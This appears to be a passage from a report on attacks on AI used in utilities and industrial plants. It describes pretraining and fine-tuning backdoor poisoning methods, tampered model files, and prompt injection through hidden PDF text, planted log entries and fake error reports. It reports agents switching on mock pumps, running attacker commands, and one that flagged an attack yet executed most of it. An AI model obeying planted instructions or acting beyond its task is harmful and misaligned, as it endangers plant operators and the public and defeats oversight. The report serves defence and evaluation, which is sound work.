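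General damage and backdoors also seem to depend on different quantities. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse language models became at predicting clean text when a share ε of their training data was corrupt. The relative loss roughly followed

Δ ≈ C εᵃ

where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. An attacker who wants to make a model generally worse therefore has to corrupt a larger share of its data, which becomes impractical as training sets grow.

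For backdoors, the number of poisoned documents seems to matter more than their share of the training text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the AI developer Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

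The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. Larger models train on more clean text, which should dilute the poison, but they also need fewer examples to learn, so the two effects may roughly cancel out.

The trigger in these experiments only made the models produce gibberish, not leak data or carry out commands. A utility would notice immediately if its maintenance summaries turned into gibberish, so this backdoor would be more of a nuisance than a danger. The researchers did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German.

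Souly and colleagues also poisoned fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts an existing model. They taught a model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. Fine-tuning attacks may need very few poisoned examples. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested small add-on files that adapt a language model. Fifteen poisoned examples reliably planted a backdoor in a model with 7 billion parameters, while a model with 1.5 billion needed 23.

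### From gibberish to commands

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the step the 2025 study had left open. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned web text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer through typed commands. The poisoned text was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server when the trigger appeared.

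The researchers compared two kinds of poisoned documents. Some imitated a conversation in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command. Others stated in ordinary technical prose that the trigger called for the command. The technical prose worked much better, perhaps because the models learned the rule as a fact that later training did not contradict. It is also harder to filter out because it looks like any other technical document.

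With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, the largest agent produced the malicious command for 92.7% of requests that contained an ordinary trigger, a file path with a particular company's name in it. An attacker would not have to insert this trigger, because the victim's own files would contain it. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the agent produced the command for 10.5% of requests. Both figures count a request as a success if the command appeared at least once in 32 attempts, so they overstate how often a single use would produce it. For example, a command that appeared in only 1% of attempts would succeed on about 28% of requests.

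Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. After the first stage of training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard tests, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. On requests without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

The 0.1% in this experiment corresponds to roughly 500,000 documents, so these results combined don't show that 250 documents can take over an agent. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500, the rare trigger worked on 1.4% of requests, again counting 32 attempts, and they trained only one model at that level. They did not test the more effective file-path trigger with so few documents. Success rose with model size, but the largest model they tested was far smaller than leading commercial ones.

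An attacker must also get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues argue in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) that attackers can do this through public discussion pages, since anyone can post there and developers' web crawlers collect the text. They also propose a method for estimating how much of that text remains after developers filter it. Image collections may be cheaper to poison, because many consist of links whose contents can change after someone has checked them. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public set of some 400 million images, would cost about $60.

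### Tampered model files and software packages

Criminals have used a simpler method than poisoning training data. They put malicious code next to a model or in the software that runs it. Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, has had several such cases. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models there that the site's scanner had not flagged. The models used Pickle, a file format that lets code run while a program loads the model. *nullifAI*, an incident summary from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, records that the code connected to an outside computer and that Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours. ReversingLabs thought the models looked like a test of the technique.

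The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a clearly criminal case from May 2026. Someone copied the description of a genuine OpenAI model and added a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets when users ran it to start the model. The page reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list and showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, although the attackers probably inflated that number.

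In November 2026 a researcher who examined 3.27 million public repositories found five with tampered models. iXBT's *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) explains that in the best-studied campaign the attackers attached a Windows program to the end of the model file, which the software that runs the model never reads. They also altered the chat template, the text that determines how the software presents a conversation to the model. The model then began each answer with a command that, if the user ran it, would extract and start the hidden program. Three other repositories were instead designed to make agents download and run a script themselves.

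In *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, an article for the Hong Kong news site HK01, 黃 (2026) adds that the attackers first published clean files, then altered the template on 26 November. The models had 2,428 downloads by the next day, so many users may have received a harmless version. A company that checked a model when it first appeared would have found nothing wrong.

The compromise of LiteLLM in March 2026 probably exposed far more organisations. LiteLLM is a software package that connects applications to different language models. It is downloaded more than 95 million times a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* (2026). On 24 March, attackers published two versions that stole passwords and access keys. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* reports that the attackers had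 compromised a maintainer's account, so the malicious versions came from the usual source.

Accounts differ on how long the versions were available. it-daily's *Supply Chain Attack* gives about 40 minutes, while the times in *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise*, an alert from the English health service's NHS Digital, imply almost three hours. The security company CloudSEK identified more than 2,500 potentially affected organisations, but this figure is not a count of confirmed thefts.

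None of these accounts identifies an electricity, water or transport operator as a victim. This is only weak evidence that none was affected, because companies rarely publish such details and a stolen access key may be used months later. LiteLLM would most likely run on a utility's office network. An intruder with stolen keys would still need a route from there to the plant, but this could be the route the utility uses to collect data for its models.

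### Signatures, older data and bills of materials

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) recommends a digital signature for each pair of data and label. When a labeller marks a pump recording as healthy, the company's software uses a secret key to calculate a signature from both the recording and the label. If someone later changes either one, the signature no longer matches and the software can reject the pair.

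Signatures protect the archive well, but they don't guarantee that the data was true when it was signed. A false pressure reading from a sensor will get a valid signature, and so will a false label from a dishonest labeller. Raff and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest giving the same data to several labellers. Signatures would not have stopped the slow poisoning of the water detector, because the attacker altered the readings before they reached the archive.

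Signed records make it easier to return to an older data set, since the company can verify that nobody has changed it, but the company must still work out when the poisoning started. If the eight-week attack on the tank detector were discovered in week eight, going back one week would leave most of the false data in place. Going back to before the attack would remove all of it, but would also remove eight weeks of data on genuine changes in the plant. A company that downloaded a language model usually cannot retrain it without the poisoned data, and the previous version may have been trained on the same web pages.

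Testing each retrained detector before installing it can catch slow changes earlier. A plant could keep a fixed set of recordings, including simulated attacks, and reject any new detector that misses an attack its predecessor caught. This test would have revealed the change in the tank detector within weeks, if the recordings included a false reading of 30 cm. An attack nobody thought to simulate could still get through.

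Kravchik and colleagues tested several technical controls. Lowering the detector's threshold made poisoning harder, but lowering it too far causes false alarms. Examining more readings together also made poisoning harder, but it reduced the detector's F1 score, which combines recall and precision, from 0.846 to between 0.824 and 0.831. On artificial data, they ran two detectors side by side, one examining 2 readings at a time and the other 22, so that either could raise the alarm. To get a large false reading past the detector, the attacker needed 8 poisoning samples for the 2-reading detector alone, 5 for the 22-reading detector alone, and 62 for both together. This is promising, but they did not repeat the test on data from the water plant.

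A bill of materials for AI lists what went into an AI component, such as its training data, the original model, later adaptations and the software packages, with the version of each. On the day of the LiteLLM attack, a utility with an up-to-date list could have checked within minutes whether any of its systems ran one of the two malicious versions. If the list also records a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, a changed chat template will no longer match its recorded fingerprint.

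The list does not show that an ingredient is safe. LiteLLM's malicious versions would have appeared on it under their correct name and source, and an entry for "public web text" would not reveal 250 bad documents. The list also depends on what suppliers disclose. A utility could reduce its exposure by waiting a few days before installing non-urgent updates, since both the LiteLLM versions and the November model files were discovered quickly. But waiting delays fixes for known weaknesses, and it does not protect against a backdoor that stays hidden for months.

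### Is poisoning unrealistic?

Raff and colleagues rate poisoning as unrealistic for the average company when the attacker has little or partial knowledge of the model, and as impractical when the attacker needs full knowledge. They argue that someone who has to alter a lot of data could usually do more harm in another way. They looked for real attacks by people with little or partial knowledge and found none, but they excluded manual attacks, such as the one in which Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to write racist messages. That exclusion matters here because Tay was vulnerable through learning from live data that outsiders controlled, and a detector that retrains on data from unprotected sensors has the same weakness.

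The newer experiments weaken the argument about quantity. An attacker can write 250 documents in an afternoon, and the developer's crawler may collect them. The risk mainly concerns the few companies that train large language models, but their customers inherit any backdoor and have little chance of finding it. The experiments do not show that anyone has poisoned a commercial model this way, and the criminals of 2025 and 2026 mostly behaved as Raff and colleagues would predict. They wanted passwords, which were easier to steal with malicious code than with poisoned training data.

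"Unrealistic" still seems a fair description for a company that trains a model on its own well-guarded records. It is less convincing for a plant that automatically retrains a detector on data from remote sensors. Raff and colleagues also say that their ratings describe an average company and may not hold for a particular one. A patient, well-informed attacker might find months of preparation worthwhile if the result were a detector that ignored an overflowing tank. The plant can cheaply remove much of this risk by having an engineer test and approve each retrained model before installing it.

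## What changes when the component is a language model that can act?

An attacker may be able to misuse a language model just by writing instructions somewhere the model will read them, which is called prompt injection. This requires no mathematics and no access to the model itself, whereas getting past an anomaly detector requires finding numbers that the detector will accept. The harm from prompt injection depends on what the model can do. A model that only writes summaries can produce a false one, but an agent might delete a file, change a password or start a pump.

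### Why language models confuse data with instructions

Programmers have largely solved a similar problem in older software. Many websites keep their records in databases that take commands written in SQL. Attackers found they could type SQL into a web form, and a carelessly written website would pass it to the database as part of a command. Programmers now send the database a command with a gap in it and send the visitor's text separately to fill the gap, so the database never treats that text as a command.

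Nobody has found an equivalent for language models. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a model only predicts the next token from the text so far. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a downloaded document form one sequence of tokens. A developer can label the document as data, and training can make the model more likely to respect the label, but the label is more text in the same sequence. David C thinks there may never be a complete fix, and that a language model may be unsuitable for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. CISA's guidance for plants likewise advises against using language models to make safety decisions.

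### From a document to a pump

Suppose an engineer asks an assistant to summarise a maintenance report. The assistant can also read and set values in the plant's control system (SCADA). An injection would work like this:

1. The agent's software sends the model the engineer's request and a list of tools, such as one that opens files and one that sets SCADA values.
2. The model replies with a request to open the report. The software opens it and adds its text to the sequence.
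3. The model predicts how the longer sequence should continue. If the report tells the assistant to start a pump, a likely continuation is a request to use the tool that sets values.
4. The software carries out the request, because it is in the right format and nothing shows which text led to it. The pump starts.

The model never operates the pump directly. Ordinary software carries out each request, and could also refuse it.

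An agent is dangerous when it reads text that outsiders can influence, has access to something valuable, and has permission to act. Removing any one of these conditions removes much of the danger. For example, an agent that reads outside mail but has no way to change or send anything can't start a pump, though it can still mislead an engineer. Agents used for hacking usually meet all three conditions too, so their targets can try to hijack them.

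In July 2025 *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown*, by a researcher writing as veganmosfet, demonstrated the whole attack on a home-made mock-up of a SCADA system. The researcher connected the mock-up to Claude, Anthropic's assistant, and asked Claude to summarise a PDF attached to an email. The visible text asked for a pay rise, but the file also contained an instruction in small white letters on a white background. Claude wrote a normal summary and switched on the mock pump. It did not need approval because, in the scenario, the engineer had grown tired of confirmation requests and clicked "always accept". With confirmations on, the engineer would have seen a request to start a pump while Claude was summarising a PDF, which would have looked very odd.

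That November, veganmosfet tested six models in *Models, Agents and Prompt Injections*, using a new mock-up and a simple agent with no confirmation step. All six switched on the pump after reading a web page with hidden text, although the tool's description warned that it controlled real equipment. One hidden text worked on all four open models, which had between 4 and 230 billion parameters. GPT-4o and GPT-5 needed different texts, and GPT-5 took the most effort.

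One researcher, veganmosfet, carried out both demonstrations on imitation equipment. They show that the chain works but not how often, because veganmosfet was looking for one successful text per model and did not measure a success rate. They also don't show how many real plants have given an assistant this kind of access.

### Instructions planted in logs

An attacker may be able to plant instructions for an agent in a utility's logs, without sending anyone a document. When an application fails, it often logs the input that caused the failure. Someone who enters input that makes the utility's customer website fail may therefore be able to put text of their choice into the logs, and an agent investigating the failure will read it. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a test for agents that run computer networks, also lists support tickets and runbooks (written procedures for operators) as places where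 attackers can hide instructions.

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) measured how well this works on agents that diagnose and repair cloud systems. The test has 42 log entries and similar records, of which 32 contain planted commands and 10 are harmless. Shah ran each five times on eight models and intercepted the agents' commands so none took effect. The agent's instructions allowed it to fix problems in one version of the test, and in another told it to report its findings without carrying out any fixes.

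| Model | Ran the planted command exactly | Ran any dangerous command | Ran the planted command despite being told not to fix anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 0.6% |
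| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

The column for any dangerous command may include commands that the attacks did not cause, because some models also ran dangerous commands after reading harmless logs. Llama did so in 44% of those trials and Claude Opus 4.6 in 18%, so the attacks may explain little of Opus's 15.6% rate under attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran no dangerous commands after reading harmless logs, so its 19.4% rate under attack suggests that the planted text influenced it, even though it never copied a planted command.

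Realistic wording mattered more than technical skill. GPT-4o resisted a blatant attempt to override its instructions in all five trials, but in all five it followed a command that cited a made-up company procedure. A model could also recognise an attack and still carry out part of it. In a case that Shah calls "sanitize and execute", Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged an entry as suspicious and removed a web address that would have received stolen data. It then issued the rest of the command, which would have changed a setting on a live system if Shah's test had not intercepted it. An operator who read only the warning might think the agent had blocked the attack.

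Shah wrote the planted commands, and the test agents could run any command, which a commercial product might not allow. The rates are therefore better evidence of how models differ than of the risk to a particular company.

### Fake error reports

In June 2026 the security company Tenet demonstrated a similar attack on commercial coding agents. Many developers use Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running applications, and some let an agent read the reports and fix the code. As The Hacker News (2026) describes it, an outsider sends Sentry a fake error report formatted to look like Sentry's own advice. When the developer asks the agent to fix outstanding errors, the agent reads the report and runs the attacker's command with the developer's full privileges. According to SC Media, the affected agents include Claude Code and Cursor, and the command in Tenet's test downloaded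 and ran a malicious software package.

The attacker doesn't have to break into anything. The connection to Sentry only supplied text, and the agent ran the command through its separate access to the developer's computer. A security review of each tool by itself could easily have approved both. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* quotes Tenet's explanation that the agent cannot check whether a real crash produced the report.

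According to Forkast, Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June. Sentry declined to change the underlying design, calling the problem "technically not defensible", but blocked one piece of text. Tenet also found that the agents ran the command even when instructed to ignore untrusted data.

This is compatible with Shah's finding that one added instruction stopped most models, because that instruction banned every fix, so a model could obey it without judging where a command had come from. Tenet's agents were supposed to fix errors while ignoring untrusted text, so they had to tell genuine advice from planted advice, which language models do unreliably.

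### Do training and filters hold when attackers adapt?

A developer can train the model to ignore planted instructions, or add a filter, usually a second model, that checks incoming text for them. Both can appear very effective against a fixed list of known attacks, but a real attacker can see how the system responds to an attempt and change the wording.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences this way, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks. Most of the defences had originally reported success rates near zero for the attacker. The adaptive attacks raised this above 90% for most of them:

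- **Prompting.** One defence marks which text to trust, and another repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, and adaptive ones more than 95%.
- **Training.** MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, went from 2% to 96%.
- **Filters.** Adaptive attacks beat three of the four filters more than 90% of the time, and the fourth 71% of the time.

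In the automated attacks on the filters, the attacker had the advantage of seeing the filter's confidence score after every attempt. But Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 people, who had less information and still found a way past every defence they faced. On a selected set of cases, the people collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

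That difference makes it hard to rely on defences that have withstood only automated attacks. *PromptArmor* (2025) reports that its filter held up well against a program that kept rewriting its attacks, but this was the developers' own test of one method. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared several defences on a small model and found that adaptive attacks raised the average success rate from 21.7% to 41.8%. That rise is much smaller than the one Nasr and colleagues found, but the resulting rate is still too high for anything that can operate equipment.

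Newer commercial models are much harder to fool. In November 2025, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that a strong attack succeeded against the model 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. The lowest figures of 2026 come from Anthropic's July system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the company's pre-release tests. On a benchmark of 1,130 attacks, an attacker had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5 within 15 attempts, compared with 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In 129 web-browsing tests, no attack succeeded when Anthropic switched on both a filter for incoming text and a second check on the agent's actions.

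The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* seems premature, because the figures are the developer's own and each browser scenario allowed only ten attempts. In a separate test of coding agents without filters, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but the attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario and succeeded at least once in 13 of 40 scenarios. Adding the filter for incoming text reduced this to 4 of 40. The attacking program was trained on earlier models, so one trained on Opus 5 itself might do better.

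The 13 scenarios also show why an average can mislead. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.0056 and k = 200, this is about 67%, or 27 of the 40 scenarios. The attacker succeeded in only 13, so the successes were concentrated in a minority of weak scenarios. A company that installs an agent is, in effect, running one scenario every day, and it can't tell from the average whether that scenario is one of the weak ones.

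A model's resistance to attack also depends on the task. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test, but that when it operated a computer through its screen, attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time by the 200th attempt. Opus 5 failed in only one of 14 scenarios in Anthropic's own test of screen use. But in an outside test in August, veganmosfet got Opus 5 to run untrusted code in 6 of 10 trials while a safety classifier was checking its actions (*Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code*, 2026).

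### Limiting what a deceived model can do

Training and filters are meant to stop attackers from fooling the model. Another approach is to expect that an attacker will eventually succeed, and to use ordinary software to limit what the model can then do. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine ways of keeping a model from revealing secrets under more than 20,000 adaptive attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only ordinary code that checked each answer before it reached the user succeeded, letting no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

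The same idea can protect actions. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, describe a design that separates planning from reading. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to read today's pump report and email a summary to a colleague, whose address the engineer types out. The model first sees only this request and the list of tools, and plans one action that changes anything: sending an email to that address. The software records this plan before the agent opens the report. The model can then read and write the summary, but before sending anything, the software checks two rules:

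- The agent may carry out only the actions in the recorded plan, in the same order.
- Every detail that decides whom or what an action affects, such as a recipient, an amount or a piece of equipment, must appear in the user's request or have the user's confirmation.

Suppose the report contains a hidden instruction to start a pump. Even if the model tries to follow it, the software blocks the action because starting the pump isn't in the plan. The software also blocks an instruction to send the email to someone else, because the engineer never gave that address. Cleverer wording doesn't help the attacker, because the plan and the engineer's request were both set before the model read the report.

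The protection has gaps, however. Hidden text can still change the wording of the summary, and a statement that a failing pump is healthy could do real harm if the colleague believes it. Hidden text can also change dates and times, which the software does not check against the request. The design also relies on the descriptions of the tools. The software classifies a tool as changing something or not partly by the first verb in its name, so a badly named tool that reads a pump's status and also resets the pump might get through.

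Other designs leave more to the model. In Progent, the agent's own model writes a list of permitted tool calls, which ordinary code then enforces. In CaMeL, the model turns the user's request into a small program, and the software that runs it tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks forbidden uses. Xu and colleagues compared these designs on 15 models, 13 of them small, in simulated office, banking and travel tasks:

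| Design | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks out of 13,935 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 59.4% | 50.2% | 2,322 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 676 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 20 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0 |

Progent's results show the danger of letting a model write its own list of permissions, since an attacker can exploit mistakes in the list. Larger models did not write safer lists. Within one model family, the attack success rate under Progent rose from 3.0% for the smallest model to 14.2% for the largest, perhaps because the larger models were better at carrying out both the user's instructions and the attacker's.

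Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, warn that researchers have tested designs of this kind mostly against fixed attacks, the method that once made training and filters look strong. In their small experiment, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written specifically against it succeeded 2.6% of the time. They used one weak model and one style of attack, so the result is only mildly encouraging. Confidence in CapLite depends less on such tests, because its two rules hold whatever the model does, provided the code is correct and the tools do what their descriptions say.

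### What the limits cost

CapLite's protection reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 50.2% to 29.0%, so the agent lost about four in ten of the tasks it would otherwise have finished. Better models may reduce this loss. In 43% of the cases where CapLite failed without any attack, the model's plan left out an action the task needed, a mistake that a stronger model should make less often. Narisetty and colleagues cite an earlier result in which CaMeL, running on a more capable model, completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

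Some of the drawbacks come from the rules themselves. A user may want the agent to read something and then decide what to do, which a plan fixed in advance cannot allow. According to the survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), most existing defences cannot support such tasks. This is a serious limitation for the agents in Shah's test, whose purpose is to find out from a log what needs fixing.

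Asking a person to approve each change would keep more of the model's usefulness, and Shah recommends it for any command that alters a system. Approval works only if the person reads the requests, and the engineer in the pump scenario had stopped reading them. A plant could require approval only for the few actions with serious consequences, so that each request still gets some attention.

David C relays a simpler rule that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who emails a water company cannot operate its pumps, so an agent reading the stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. According to The Record, the rule's proponent admitted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

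That drawback may be acceptable for a plant. An agent that only reads logs and suggests repairs can still save an engineer hours of searching, and the engineer can carry out the repair. After the November trial, veganmosfet recommended removing every tool that lets an agent change SCADA values and configuring the SCADA system itself to reject such changes. The second step matters because an agent with command-line access might find another way to control the pump.

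## How often do such attacks happen, and how much protection is worth paying for?

Researchers can hide a disturbance from a water plant's anomaly detector and make a language model switch on a mock pump. A company deciding how much to spend on protection also needs to know how often criminals and hostile states carry out such attacks, and what successful ones cost. The public record contains few cases, and the best-documented attacks on infrastructure in 2026 did not involve fooling a model.

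### Eight cases and one large theft

To find attacks outside the laboratory, Raff and colleagues searched MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI that the US non-profit organisation MITRE maintains. They left out any case that had no other detailed account, and any case in which people fooled the model by hand. They then added well-known studies that claimed to describe practical or real-world attacks, which gave them eight cases. They checked each one for six problems that would make it a poor guide to real danger:

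- The attacker had an easier way to achieve the same goal.
- The attack would not give a real attacker what they wanted.
- Existing techniques outside machine learning would largely prevent it.
- It took place in a purely academic setting, with curated data and no surrounding system.
- Academics attacked a realistic or even a working system, but without malice, so it is unclear who would do it in earnest.
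- Outsiders found the weakness and told the owner, who dealt with it. A criminal had reason to use it, but perhaps nobody did.

Seven of the eight cases had at least one of these problems. In one, researchers avoided face recognition by wearing a hat with a strange printed pattern, which may well attract a guard's attention. In another, researchers copied a commercial translation service by sending it sentences and training their own model on the answers. They copied only one pair of languages. The real services cover more than 100 languages, so a thief would have to repeat the work over 5,000 times and might as well build a translator from scratch. A trick for fooling voice recognition seemed to need a room of known size with the loudspeaker at a set distance from the microphone. In three cases, outsiders disclosed a weakness: one in Proofpoint's spam filter, one in Cylance's malware detector,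 and a badly configured web service that exposed a face-recognition company's code and training data.

Only one case was clearly a successful crime. A Chinese government tax office used face recognition to validate invoices. Criminals stole photographs of other people, used deepfakes to make the faces respond as if live, and collected $77 million. Raff and colleagues think the office could have prevented most of the fraud by registering people in person and giving each a cryptographic key. The remaining case had none of the six problems but was barely an attack on AI. In 2011 Google produced evidence that Microsoft's Bing was copying its search results, which Microsoft denied. Neither the alleged copying nor Google's detection of it required machine learning.

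These eight cases can't give a rate of attack, because nobody knows how many attacks went unrecorded or how many models were exposed. None of them involved a power or water plant. The catalogue has grown since, but its size is a poor measure of how often attacks happen, because it includes exercises as well as real attacks. The security company Trend Micro, announcing a case of its own, said only 31 had been accepted since 2020, and Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* lists 42 "real-world" cases by November 2025. According to Practical DevSecOps, a training company, ATLAS labels each case as either an incident observed in the wild or an exercise. MITRE (2024) likewise describes its new cases as coming from real attacks or from realistic red-team exercises, in which testers play the attacker.

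### What attackers did to infrastructure in 2026

In January 2026 an intruder broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey in Mexico. *AI in the Breach*, an account by the industrial security company Dragos, draws on more than 350 files from the intrusion, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. Following the intruder's instructions, Anthropic's Claude planned much of the work and wrote and corrected the tools, including a 17,000-line script. The intruder used OpenAI's GPT models to analyse the data collected.

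The intruder had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment. While mapping the office network, Claude found a server that linked it to the plant's systems, identified it as a valuable target and tried a long list of likely passwords on its login page. None worked, and Dragos found no further evidence that the intruder reached the plant's systems. Dragos also concluded that Claude had used publicly documented techniques and contributed nothing new against industrial systems. However, Claude did in hours what would normally take days or weeks.

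The intruder used AI as a tool, and nobody attacked any AI that the utility may have had. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) still lists the case in its incident monitor, as *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026), because the intruder used AI systems. That may suit the monitor's purpose, but anyone who counted its entries to estimate how often people attack AI would wrongly include this one.

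Other attackers did reach plant equipment, by simpler means. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory from seven US agencies (AA26-097A), describes tampering that began by March 2026. The attackers found badly configured industrial controllers that were directly reachable from the internet and connected to them with the manufacturers' own programming software. They copied the controllers' programs, then changed or deleted parts of them. They also falsified the data on operators' screens. The changes disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without anyone in the control room knowing.

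These attackers got much the same result that someone fooling an anomaly detector would hope for, but they did it by editing fixed rules, and no learned model was involved. The advisory recommends simple remedies: taking the controllers off the open internet and, on some controllers, turning a physical switch to the "run" position.

The tampering spread in the summer. MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Water Utilities to Disconnect Exposed Systems* reports incidents at water utilities in at least seven states after 27 July, and attacks on more than 30 municipal systems in Minnesota. Attackers changed passwords to lock operators out, and some utilities had to run their equipment by hand or tell residents to boil their water. Nationally, CISA says more than 100 water systems were targeted in July (TechRadar, *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*). The FBI and Minnesota had not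 publicly named a culprit by the end of July, but *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (Musheno, 2026) attributes the attacks to Iran.

In August, attackers again used AI as a tool. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, reports that US agencies warned of AI-generated scripts for attacking Siemens controllers. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* adds that the attackers disguised their tools as ordinary monitoring software and seemed to be preparing for later disruption. Security experts quoted in Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* say that AI reduces the time and expertise an attacker needs, but that the weaknesses already existed.

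The damage in the United States was mostly small. Axios describes changes in water pressure and precautionary boil-water notices. In November the Azerbaijani news agency Report quoted the US Homeland Security secretary as saying that Iranian attacks had historically been localised and had done minimal damage to poorly protected sites (*US warns of increased Iranian cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*, 2026). None of these accounts describes an attacker fooling or corrupting a machine-learning model inside a plant.

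### Why the record is thin

Attackers may have left AI in plants alone because they had easier ways to attack. The events of 2026 support this explanation well. Someone who can rewrite a controller's program and the operators' screens gains nothing by working out which false readings will get past a neural network. Raff and colleagues make the same argument about hospitals. An attacker could in principle alter a medical scan so that a model detects cancer where there is none, but anyone with that much access could more easily edit the patient's record.

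This reason for the thin record may not last. As utilities disconnect their controllers and replace default passwords, the easy routes will close, and attacking a model will become more attractive by comparison. Raff and colleagues expect that if a company improves only its ordinary security and its models' accuracy, attacking the models will eventually become the easiest option.

There may also have been few models to attack. In SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure*, John Watters of the security company iCounter says a typical water utility in the American Midwest has one IT person, who looks after everything from email to the treatment plant's controllers. Such a utility is unlikely to run a learned anomaly detector that an attacker would have to get past. Larger operators probably use more AI, but without a count of the models in plants,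 it is hard to say how much of the gap is due to a lack of models. If much of it is, attacks should become more common as utilities install more of them.

Attacks may also have gone unrecognised. A successful evasion attack produces no alarm, and the missed fault later looks much like drift. To tell the two apart, an investigator would need the exact readings the model received and some knowledge of how such attacks work. Raff and colleagues cite surveys in which most practitioners were unfamiliar with attacks on machine learning, and one sample of 28 companies in which only six were ready to assign staff to building robust models. In the Monterrey case, the utility might never have learned how much of the work Claude did if Gambit Security, which investigated the wider campaign, had not recovered a large collection of material from it.

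Poor reporting probably can't explain everything, though. Utilities reported dozens of attacks within days in July 2026, because locked-out operators and notices to boil water are hard to overlook. If an attacker had fooled a model and caused an overflow or a blackout, somebody would at least have investigated the physical damage. The attacks most likely to go unnoticed are those that do little harm or prepare for later harm, such as the slow poisoning of a detector.

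Easier routes seem to deserve the most weight, since the evidence for them is direct. But a record of few attacks would be weak reassurance even if every attack were discovered. When n independent observations include no attack, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. If 1,000 plants had each run a learned detector for a year and nobody had found an attack on any of them, the annual risk could still be as high as 0.3% per plant, or 3% if investigators would recognise only one attack in ten.

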